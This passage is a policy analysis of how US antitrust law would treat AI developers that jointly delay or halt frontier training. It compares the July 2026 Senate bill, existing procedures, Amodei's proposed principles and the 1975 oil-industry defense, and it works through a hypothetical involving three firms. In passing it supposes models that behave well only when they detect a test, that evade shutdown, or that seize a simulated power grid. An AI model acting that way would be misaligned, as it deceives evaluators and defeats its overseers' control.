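Companies could not use the information-sharing protection to fix prices, divide markets, monopolize, organize boycotts or exchange price and cost data. These exclusions don't apply to agreements to delay AI, perhaps because the drafters worried that a plaintiff would describe any joint delay as a boycott or a division of the market.

The omission leaves room for abuse, because the bill protects agreements to limit the development "of artificial intelligence" without specifying that the development must be the companies' own. Cedar, Maple and a cloud provider might agree to deny Oak computing power until Oak joins the halt. This would ordinarily look like a boycott, but under the bill they could argue that they only wanted to reduce a covered risk. They would still have to prove it, and a judge might doubt the motives of companies that had just cut off a competitor.

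#### What the government would do

Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval or have to wait for a reply, so they could stop training the same day. The bill does not require officials to attend their meetings, and companies that only share information would not have to give notice.

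The department would have to keep the notices from the public and could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction and to pursue one. Keeping the notices secret would protect details of dangerous capabilities, but customers might not find out about an agreement to delay products they were waiting for.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that violates antitrust law if the companies failed to prove their defense. Even if they proved it, the court could stop the agreement if the Attorney General showed that it would probably increase covered risks overall. AI development by China is one of those risks, so an Attorney General who thought a halt would let China overtake the United States could challenge the halt on that ground. The judge would then have to hear evidence about whether a halt makes people safer, a question the Supreme Court refused to consider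 in *Professional Engineers*.

The bill uses the 2015 cybersecurity law's definition of antitrust law, which includes state antitrust laws consistent with the federal ones. Customers could still sue, and the bill offers no defense against breach-of-contract claims, such as those from data center owners.

#### Where the bill stands

Gold (2026) reported on September 17, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill earlier that year. It is unclear whether the exemption survived later negotiations. If the separate bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

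The Democrats will then control both chambers, which may help Schiff, but the President would normally have to sign the bill. The "moat-digging" remark that Law360 reported suggests he might not.

### What existing law offers

Companies and officials could also use procedures and statutes that already exist. These are more useful for sharing information than for a halt.

| Option | What it offers | Would it protect a training halt? |
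|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's current intentions about a particular plan | Not against private or state lawsuits |
| New agency guidelines | A general account of how the agencies judge cooperation between competitors | Not against private or state lawsuits |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason for joint research, and lower damages in some cases | Probably not |
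| 2015 cybersecurity law | Protection for exchanging information about cyber threats | No |

#### Letters and guidelines

Developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter like the ones the oil companies received in 1971. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) suggests that the department could encourage developers to apply. But the answer often takes months, according to Just Security. That might be soon enough for a halt planned for next year, but it would be too late if Cedar had just found out that its model could attack power grids.

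Customers could sue despite a favorable letter, as the Hunts did. If the department refused to issue one, a plaintiff could later use the request to show that the companies knew their plan was risky.

General guidelines would save companies from asking about every project. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000, including "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected the law, according to Felstead. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal, so he may be open to new guidelines even though he distrusts the developers' request for an exemption.

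In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into replacing the guidelines. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute were among those that asked the agencies to address AI. According to Just Security, the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security risks by August 4. They probably still hadn't by mid-November, because experts answering the U.S. Chamber of Commerce were then discussing such guidance as something the agencies might provide.

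Agency guidance could reassure lawyers about joint testing or reports of dangerous behavior. It would reassure them less about a halt, because courts could still condemn one as an output restriction despite the guidance. The Trump administration promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation by foreign competitors, so guidance on that subject seems much more likely than guidance on slowing down.

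#### The joint research law

Besides guaranteeing the rule of reason, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, instead of three times that amount, for companies that notify the government of a joint venture. But Just Security points out that the notification process suits formal contracts, whereas researchers who find a dangerous flaw may need to call a competitor that day.

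The act excludes output restrictions, so it probably doesn't cover a halt. Felstead suggests amending the act to allow restrictions with a demonstrable link to reducing risk, under a transparent process with time limits and reviews. Congress could limit the change to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability.

The amendment would help with a brief pause in response to a particular danger. But if it only guaranteed that courts would apply the rule of reason, developers would still have to show that the pause benefited competition. Congress would also have to tell courts to count safety as a benefit, or give developers a separate defense.

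#### The cybersecurity law as a model

The agencies' April 2014 statement on sharing information about cyber threats left some uncertainty, and 20 months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under that law, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging certain information, or helping each other with it, for cybersecurity purposes.

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this wording already covers some AI safety research. If Cedar's model found a flaw in the software that runs power grids, Cedar could probably share the flaw with Maple as a cyber threat. The law would fit poorly if Cedar instead learned that its model behaved well only when it detected a test. Felstead therefore recommends an explicit protection for AI.

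Schiff and Banks borrowed the 2015 law's approach to information and assistance. They added protection for joint delays, which matters most for a halt but has no track record.

### A law that orders the halt

Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by requiring developers to halt training, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. The Supreme Court used this reasoning in 1986, when a landlord challenged rent control in Berkeley, California. The city had imposed the maximum rents, so landlords who complied were not conspiring to fix them.

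If Congress banned training runs above a certain size for six months, Cedar, Maple and Oak would all have to stop, and so would a fourth developer that had never wanted a halt. Officials could inspect data centers and punish cheating, so the companies wouldn't need to police each other.

The three companies would still risk antitrust liability if they went beyond what the law required. If the ban ended in June and they agreed to wait until August, they could not claim that Congress required the extra two months. The same would be true if they met privately to decide which of them would use an exception for medical research.

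A promise the government encourages is also different from a legal duty. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that AI chief executives have signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under *Socony*, signing such a document would not by itself protect companies that agreed to train more slowly.

#### Amodei's November principles

By the end of November, Amodei was putting more emphasis on legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his view that people shouldn't rely on big technology companies to regulate themselves as "a complete solution". One careless developer could put the public at risk, however careful the others were.

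Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, based his outline for a law on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release or an internal training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
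4. A speed limit prevents AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
5. The law controls how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

None of the five principles is an antitrust exemption. If an agency blocked Cedar's training run under the second principle, Cedar would stop because the agency ordered it to. The fifth could produce something close to a general halt. Amodei wants a qualified agency to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. If Cedar, Maple and Oak all reached the same level with inadequate safeguards, the agency could stop all three. Each could resume when its own safeguards were good enough, without waiting for the others. Parekh calls this close to a license to train.

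For the speed limit, Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to help build better ones. This isn't a halt, because the company could keep training while it waits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

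Amodei does not want a full halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian countries must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China kept racing, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

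#### The problems with a government order

Officials would need to decide which models were too dangerous to train, and they may not get a clear answer from the science of risk assessment. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive" decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments, but would still rather give officials this power than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

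The details could also make the government's power to block models very narrow. An earlier draft from Anthropic would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The newer test in the November essay, "unacceptable risk to the public", could cover much more, so it would be easier to order a halt based on uncertain evidence about future models.

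The biggest obstacle is probably political. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation. Congress could override a veto, but only with many Republican votes. States could pass their own laws, which is one reason Amodei intends his principles for them too. But a single state would have trouble stopping training in data centers elsewhere.

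OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, took a different approach on the day of Amodei's essay, calling for shared limits on AI capabilities that would rise only as developers proved their safeguards. According to Parekh, they named no role for government. If the limits came from an agreement between the companies, they would raise the same antitrust problem.

### The arguments over a new exemption

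#### A narrow shield

The best case for legal protection involves short release delays that only work if several companies take part. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted partners early access to its Mythos model so they could strengthen their cyber defenses. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.6. Limiting access also makes it harder for Chinese companies to copy a model through distillation, but if another American company releases an equally capable model to everyone, the Chinese companies can copy that one instead. Just Security points out that the American companies would have to coordinate their releases, and that a court might treat this as an output restriction.

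AI developers might also want to give the government more time to test new models. A recent executive order set up a voluntary 30-day review before release. Several developers might prefer 90 days, but each would worry that its competitors would release their models two months sooner. Antitrust protection would let them agree to wait, which could help the public even if nobody stopped training.

Critics can object that existing law probably already allows most useful cooperation. Miller argues that existing avenues offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Just Security replies that companies need certainty as well as permission. The 2015 cybersecurity law may not have changed much of what companies could legally do, but it made the rules far clearer. That clarity matters to startups that can't afford a long legal review and to researchers who would rather drop an idea than wait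 for one.

This argument is strong for sharing information. If one developer sends another a description of a dangerous flaw, it should usually be able to prove why it did so. The argument is weaker for a general halt, because under the exclusive-purpose test, cautious lawyers would worry that any email mentioning money could suggest another purpose. The July bill would give developers a defense that they don't have now, but they might still be afraid to rely on it.

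#### Guidance without an exemption

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce quotes seven answers from its antitrust experts. Four reject an exemption but see a use for guidance, two simply oppose an exemption, and one would accept either an exemption or guidance. The arguments are useful, but they aren't a reliable measure of opinion in the field because the Chamber selected the experts and didn't name them.

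One expert said companies have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another thought that Congress would write a rigid rule and that past exemptions gave little reason for optimism. Guidance is also easier to change than a statute, which helps when the technology moves so quickly. An expert who opposed any special treatment suggested that a standards organization might deal with safety under existing law.

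Supporters of a shield reply that guidance binds neither private plaintiffs nor the states. This objection is serious because the plaintiffs in *Buist* are customers. One of the experts who favored guidance also wished they were more confident that today's agencies would handle the matter well.

The two sides may also want different things. The Chamber asked about slowing the rollout of new capabilities, and several experts answered by defending "legitimate" or narrow cooperation. Someone who wants companies to compare safety tests but not to stop training together could reasonably think guidance is enough, but guidance is a poor solution for anyone who wants a general halt to be legal.

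#### No special protection

Hanley and Rao have sound economic reasons to suspect that the request for an exemption is a ruse. A cartel makes money by getting competitors to hold back, and a training halt also gets competitors to hold back, though for a different reason. Outsiders may find it hard to tell a halt meant to prevent a disaster from one meant to save billions of dollars in computing costs.

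In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race. The company was preparing to go public and had reported two consecutive profitable quarters. A leading company could benefit from an agreement that stops others from catching up, even if its executives sincerely fear the technology.

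Just Security replies that the July bill's safeguards would make abuse highly unlikely. The companies would have to prove their good faith and notify the Justice Department of any joint delay, and they could face an injunction. The burden of proof is a real protection, but the notice is weaker because the public would never see it and officials would not have to respond. An understaffed or friendly Justice Department might ignore it, leaving customers to uncover the agreement themselves.

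Amodei's November principles address a different part of the criticism by having the government set the limits. But legislation could take years, and companies may need to discuss dangerous models before then. Hanley and Rao therefore favor structured safety talks without an antitrust exemption "until real leadership arrives in Washington".

Such talks would have to stay within ordinary antitrust law. Cedar could tell Maple and Oak how its model evaded shutdown, and the three could compare ways to detect the problem. An independent chair and a published record would make it harder for the companies to start discussing release dates or prices. If Maple then asked the others to stop training until they found a solution, the chair would have to end that discussion, and each company would have to decide for itself whether to stop training.

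## What the oil defense could and could not supply for a training halt

Congress could give AI developers an antitrust defense like the one it gave oil companies in 1975, for joint steps that officials have approved in advance. Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison of section 252 with an AI training halt. Just Security traces the July 2026 bill to the 2015 cybersecurity law, not to the oil defense. The oil comparison that came up in 2026 was an unflattering one to OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that limits output to support prices. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubted that AI companies would come to resemble OPEC, because Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted no part of such a group and tech executives seemed too competitive.

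The closest study is O'Keefe's *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*, which looks for lessons in twelve American antitrust cases influenced by national security. In a 1940 case, the government accused the American company Bausch & Lomb and Germany's Carl Zeiss of agreeing to stay out of each other's markets for optical instruments. It said their cartel was hurting war production, so competition and security both favored breaking it up. With a training halt, competition and security could conflict. In such conflicts, O'Keefe found that economic considerations have gained weight over time and that presidents play an important part in resolving them.

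Twelve cases are a small sample, as O'Keefe acknowledges, and they mostly concern decisions by enforcers, not defenses written by Congress. Still, they suggest that developers shouldn't count on the Justice Department to overlook a halt that might make the country safer.

### A stock release adds supply, and a halt withholds it

Buyers benefit when governments release oil, so few of them have a reason to sue the companies that advised on the release. A training halt would delay products that customers want, so any subscriber might sue the developers.

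This difference affects how Congress would have to word a defense. Section 252 does not protect acts "taken for the purpose of injuring competition" (U.S. Code). This exclusion poses little risk to an oil company that advises a government on selling more oil. But a joint training halt would stop AI developers from competing with each other, and a plaintiff could argue that this was its purpose. The developers would answer that they wanted to prevent a disaster and that reducing competition was only the means. A court might accept this, but if Congress copied the oil wording, developers would have to win that argument in every case.

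A defense that covers an output restriction would have a precedent, because the oil companies' Voluntary Agreement lets them cut production to carry out allocation.

The oil defense is a limited precedent, though. Under allocation, countries share the oil that remains, and some companies may pump more while others pump less. In a training halt, every participant cuts back, and no customer gets the model that would have been trained. Allocation is also the part of the oil arrangement that most resembles a halt, and governments have never used it in an emergency.

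### Who owns the product, and who has to stop

In a stock release, governments decide how much oil to sell and when, because they own or control the stocks. US companies mainly advise, and officials can ignore advice that looks self-serving. AI developers own their models, so in a halt they would have to stop the training themselves.

Officials would therefore have to supervise developers' training, not only their meetings. A federal employee at an IEA meeting can hear most of what matters when oil companies are giving advice, but one who attended every meeting about a halt could still miss a secret training run.

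Section 252 also carries out an existing treaty, which sets the threshold for allocating oil, the formula for sharing it and the procedure for deciding. No treaty sets such rules for a training halt. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Congress could pass a defense without a treaty, but it would have to write the rules for a halt itself, and they would not bind other governments.

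### Barrels are easier to count than dangers

In an oil shortage, the IEA can calculate how much supply its members have lost, so governments have a common figure even though they may disagree about whether to act. No comparable figure exists for the danger of an AI model.

Some measurements of AI come close. Felstead reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles about every four months. But a model that can work alone for a long time isn't necessarily dangerous. The Institute for Progress, a policy research group, finds evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research but says the resulting speedup and the risks are less well understood. It also calls "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies.

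The institute still supports some preparation now, partly because a public backlash could otherwise produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centers. Writing a test in advance would also make it harder for a company to argue for whichever threshold its rival had just crossed.

A defense for AI developers would need a new body, or a much stronger existing one, to apply the test. Felstead notes that, by Anthropic's own account, no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build. By contrast, when Congress wrote section 252, the IEA already existed and had staff to calculate shortages.

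### An illustrative defense for a halt

Felstead calls for a narrow mechanism with conditions that keep companies from using safety as a cover for collusion. The last column of the table outlines one, invented for illustration, that nobody has proposed in Congress. It borrows mostly from section 252 and adds a federal testing office that publishes its tests in advance.

| Feature | Section 252 | Section 708 | July 2026 bill | Possible halt statute (illustration) |
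|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None for planning or data; an actual or approaching disruption for stock releases; a presidential finding that the treaty requires it for allocation | A presidential finding of a possible direct threat to national defense | A covered AI security risk; for a joint delay, the companies describe it in a notice | None for approved planning; for a halt, a model fails a published danger test and the President declares a halt |
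| Who decides | The Attorney General approves plans; the President declares an emergency | A senior official sponsors the agreement; the Attorney General must find that nothing less restrictive would work | The companies, although the Attorney General can ask a court to stop them | The Attorney General approves plans in advance, using section 708's test; the President starts the halt |
| Conduct covered | Planning, data and help with stock releases; allocation in a declared emergency | Whatever the approved agreement or plan covers | Sharing information and assistance; delaying or limiting AI | Planning, verification and stopping training runs above a set size; nothing on prices or customers |
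| Supervision | A federal employee at meetings; monitoring by the Justice Department and FTC | Similar, and the defense requires active supervision | No regular supervision | As in section 252, plus inspectors who check computing use |
| Records | Full records of meetings and other communications | Transcripts of drafting meetings; records of how companies carry out the agreement | A notice before a joint delay; no general record-keeping duty | As in section 252, plus logs of large training runs |
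| Burden of proof | The company, but the opponent must prove a purpose of injuring competition | The company, but the opponent must prove a purpose of violating antitrust law | The company, including good faith and an exclusive purpose | The company, but the opponent must prove that it mainly wanted to raise prices or shut out a rival |
| Duration | No end date for the agreement; renewable 90-day emergencies | Five years, renewable | No limit | Five years for plans; 90 days for a halt, renewable after a new test |
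| State and private antitrust claims | Plaintiffs can sue; the company can use the defense | Same | Same, for state laws consistent with federal law | Same |
| Contract claims | A defense, only in a declared emergency | A defense in an "emergency", with a duty to limit the other side's loss | No defense | Section 708's defense, only during a declared halt |

The draft has officials approve plans before any model fails a test, because approval is slow. The Energy Department issued its section 708 rules for nuclear companies in August 2025, and the Justice Department (2026) announced its approval of their agreement the following April. If METR's trend continued over those eight months, the length of tasks AI can complete would quadruple.

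The draft also assigns judgments about safety and competition to different bodies. The testing office would decide whether a model had failed, and the Attorney General would consider only whether the plan restricted competition more than necessary. One antitrust expert quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said that weighing safety against competition was beyond the "remit and expertise" of the antitrust agencies. The expert also feared that if they accepted safety as a reason to limit competition, other social and economic goals would follow. Under the draft, Congress would have limited the exception to one kind of danger.

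The oil defense's biggest weakness for a training halt is that it depends on the President, and Trump has already rejected a slowdown. Developers might have an approved plan and a failed test, and the President could still refuse to act. Under the July bill, they could send a notice and stop training the same day, but with far less supervision.

### Three developers use the draft

Suppose Congress has passed the draft, and Cedar, Maple and Oak want to prepare for a halt. Cedar and Maple are American, and Oak is a French company with customers in the United States. All three have accepted invitations to take part.

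#### Planning before a halt

In January, the three companies write a plan at a transcribed meeting chaired by a federal employee. They discuss how large a training run must be for the halt to apply and how quickly each company could shut one down. The defense covers these talks because the companies are developing a plan under the statute. Subscribers could still sue, but the companies could show the judge an official invitation and a record of what they said.

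The defense would not cover everything executives say about a halt. If Cedar's chief executive promised on social media to slow down when Maple did, the promise would be made outside the approved meetings, and subscribers could quote it in a lawsuit like *Buist*. The companies can only prepare until the Attorney General approves the plan in March, so they would also lose the defense if they stopped training the day after a January meeting.

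#### A model fails the test

In June, Cedar's new model takes over the control system of a simulated power grid, which counts as a failure under the published test. Maple complains that the test was unrealistic because the simulated grid had weak passwords. Oak points out that its model passed. The testing office repeats the test with stronger passwords, the model takes over the control system again, and the President declares a 90-day halt.

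If subscribers sue, the judge asks whether the office made its finding, whether the President declared the halt and whether the companies followed the plan. The judge doesn't have to decide whether the model was dangerous or whether safety can justify less competition, so the developers avoid the problem that defeated the engineers in *Professional Engineers*. Maple can still complain about the test, but it should do so to the testing office.

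If the President had declined to declare a halt, Cedar could still have shelved its model alone, but Maple and Oak could not safely have promised Cedar that they would stop too.

#### Checking that everyone has stopped

The plan bars new training runs above a set size and requires the companies to stop any already under way. They can still serve customers and run small experiments. Each company gives the testing office its computing logs, and inspectors visit the data centers.

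Cedar could learn from Maple's logs, for example, that Maple had 100,000 chips and was using 80,000 of them to serve customers. Cedar could then judge how popular Maple's products were and how much room Maple had to grow. The office therefore tells the other companies only whether Maple has complied. Even a total for all three companies could reveal too much, as oil data can when only a few companies supply a country.

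A halt requires companies to share less information than oil allocation does. Two oil companies that swap cargoes have to know each other's schedules. Cedar only has to know whether Maple has stopped training, and an official can tell it yes or no. But the official depends on inspectors, and if they can't tell a large training run from ordinary customer traffic, Cedar may suspect Maple of cheating and want to see Maple's logs for itself.

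#### A side deal on prices

In July, with no new models coming, Cedar and Maple agree to raise their subscriptions from $20 to $30 a month. The plan doesn't cover prices, so the defense fails, as it did for Alder and Birch's gasoline deal. If they have 10 million subscribers between them and keep the higher price for three months, the overcharge comes to $300 million, and a court would triple it to $900 million.

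The price deal wouldn't automatically make the halt illegal. Under the draft, as under section 252, the court looks at each action, and stopping the training runs was part of the approved plan. But the subscribers could use the price deal as evidence that Cedar and Maple had joined the halt mainly to raise prices. If the subscribers proved this, both companies would lose their protection for the halt as well. Oak, which didn't know about the deal, would keep its protection.

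The same deal would hurt Cedar and Maple more under the U.S. Senate bill of July 2026, because they would have to prove that reducing AI risk was almost their only purpose. That would be very hard after they had raised prices together.

#### Two broken contracts

Cedar promised a bank its new model by September and can't deliver it. It is in the same position as an oil company that has sent a customer's cargo to another country under an approved plan. The halt is the main reason for the breach, so the contract defense applies. Cedar still has to limit the bank's loss, perhaps by extending its access to the old model.

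Maple's problem is harder. It had agreed to pay a cloud company $300 million for computing power from July to September, and it no longer needs most of it. Maple stops paying and raises the contract defense. The cloud company replies that the halt stopped Maple from training a model but didn't stop it from paying. That reply is strong because Congress wrote the oil defense with companies that can't deliver in mind, and Maple is a buyer.

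Congress could extend the draft to cover Maple, but the cloud company would then bear the cost of a halt it had no part in. If the cloud company rented the chips to someone else for $200 million, it would still lose $100 million. There is a good case for making Maple pay that loss. A developer that still owes money for chips it isn't using saves less by halting, so it is easier to believe it stopped for safety reasons.

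#### The French developer

Oak can use the defense in American courts because it is a participant like the others. None of the three can use it in Europe, where Cedar and Maple also sell their models, because the US statute doesn't bind the European Commission or a French court. They could not get the kind of formal exemption the oil companies once had there, so they would need either some other assurance from Europe before the halt or a European law of their own.

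Inspection could also fail abroad. If French law barred Oak from giving its computing logs to US officials, Oak would break the rules of the plan and lose its defense. Cedar and Maple would no longer know whether Oak had stopped training. French officials could check the data centers and tell US officials whether it had, but the two governments would have to agree on how to do this.

Oak can't be treated as an unusual case. According to Felstead, Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause requires well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. The oil companies also needed to cooperate across borders, and the IEA organized that cooperation.

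#### The end of the halt

In September, Cedar shows that it can stop its model from attacking power grids, and the testing office repeats the test. The model passes, so the President has no basis for extending the halt another 90 days, and it ends.

The draft leaves out the 90 days that oil companies get to finish what they have begun. Developers have nothing to finish when a halt ends, and another 90 days would double its length without a new test. Maple and Oak can resume training the morning after the halt ends. They have no defense if they agree to wait until Cedar has caught up, or to release their new models in different months that autumn.

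A court might also end a halt early by ruling that the President had no grounds to declare it. The developers might then lose their protection for the weeks when they had relied on the declaration. Section 252 protects companies for what they did before the Attorney General revoked a plan, but it doesn't address a declaration that a court later overturns. A neighboring provision of the Defense Production Act, section 707, protects people who obey an order under the act that later turns out to be invalid (U.S. Code). It wouldn't cover a voluntary halt under a different statute, so Congress would need to add a similar rule to the draft. Without one, a cautious company might wait for the courts to rule on the declaration before it stopped training.
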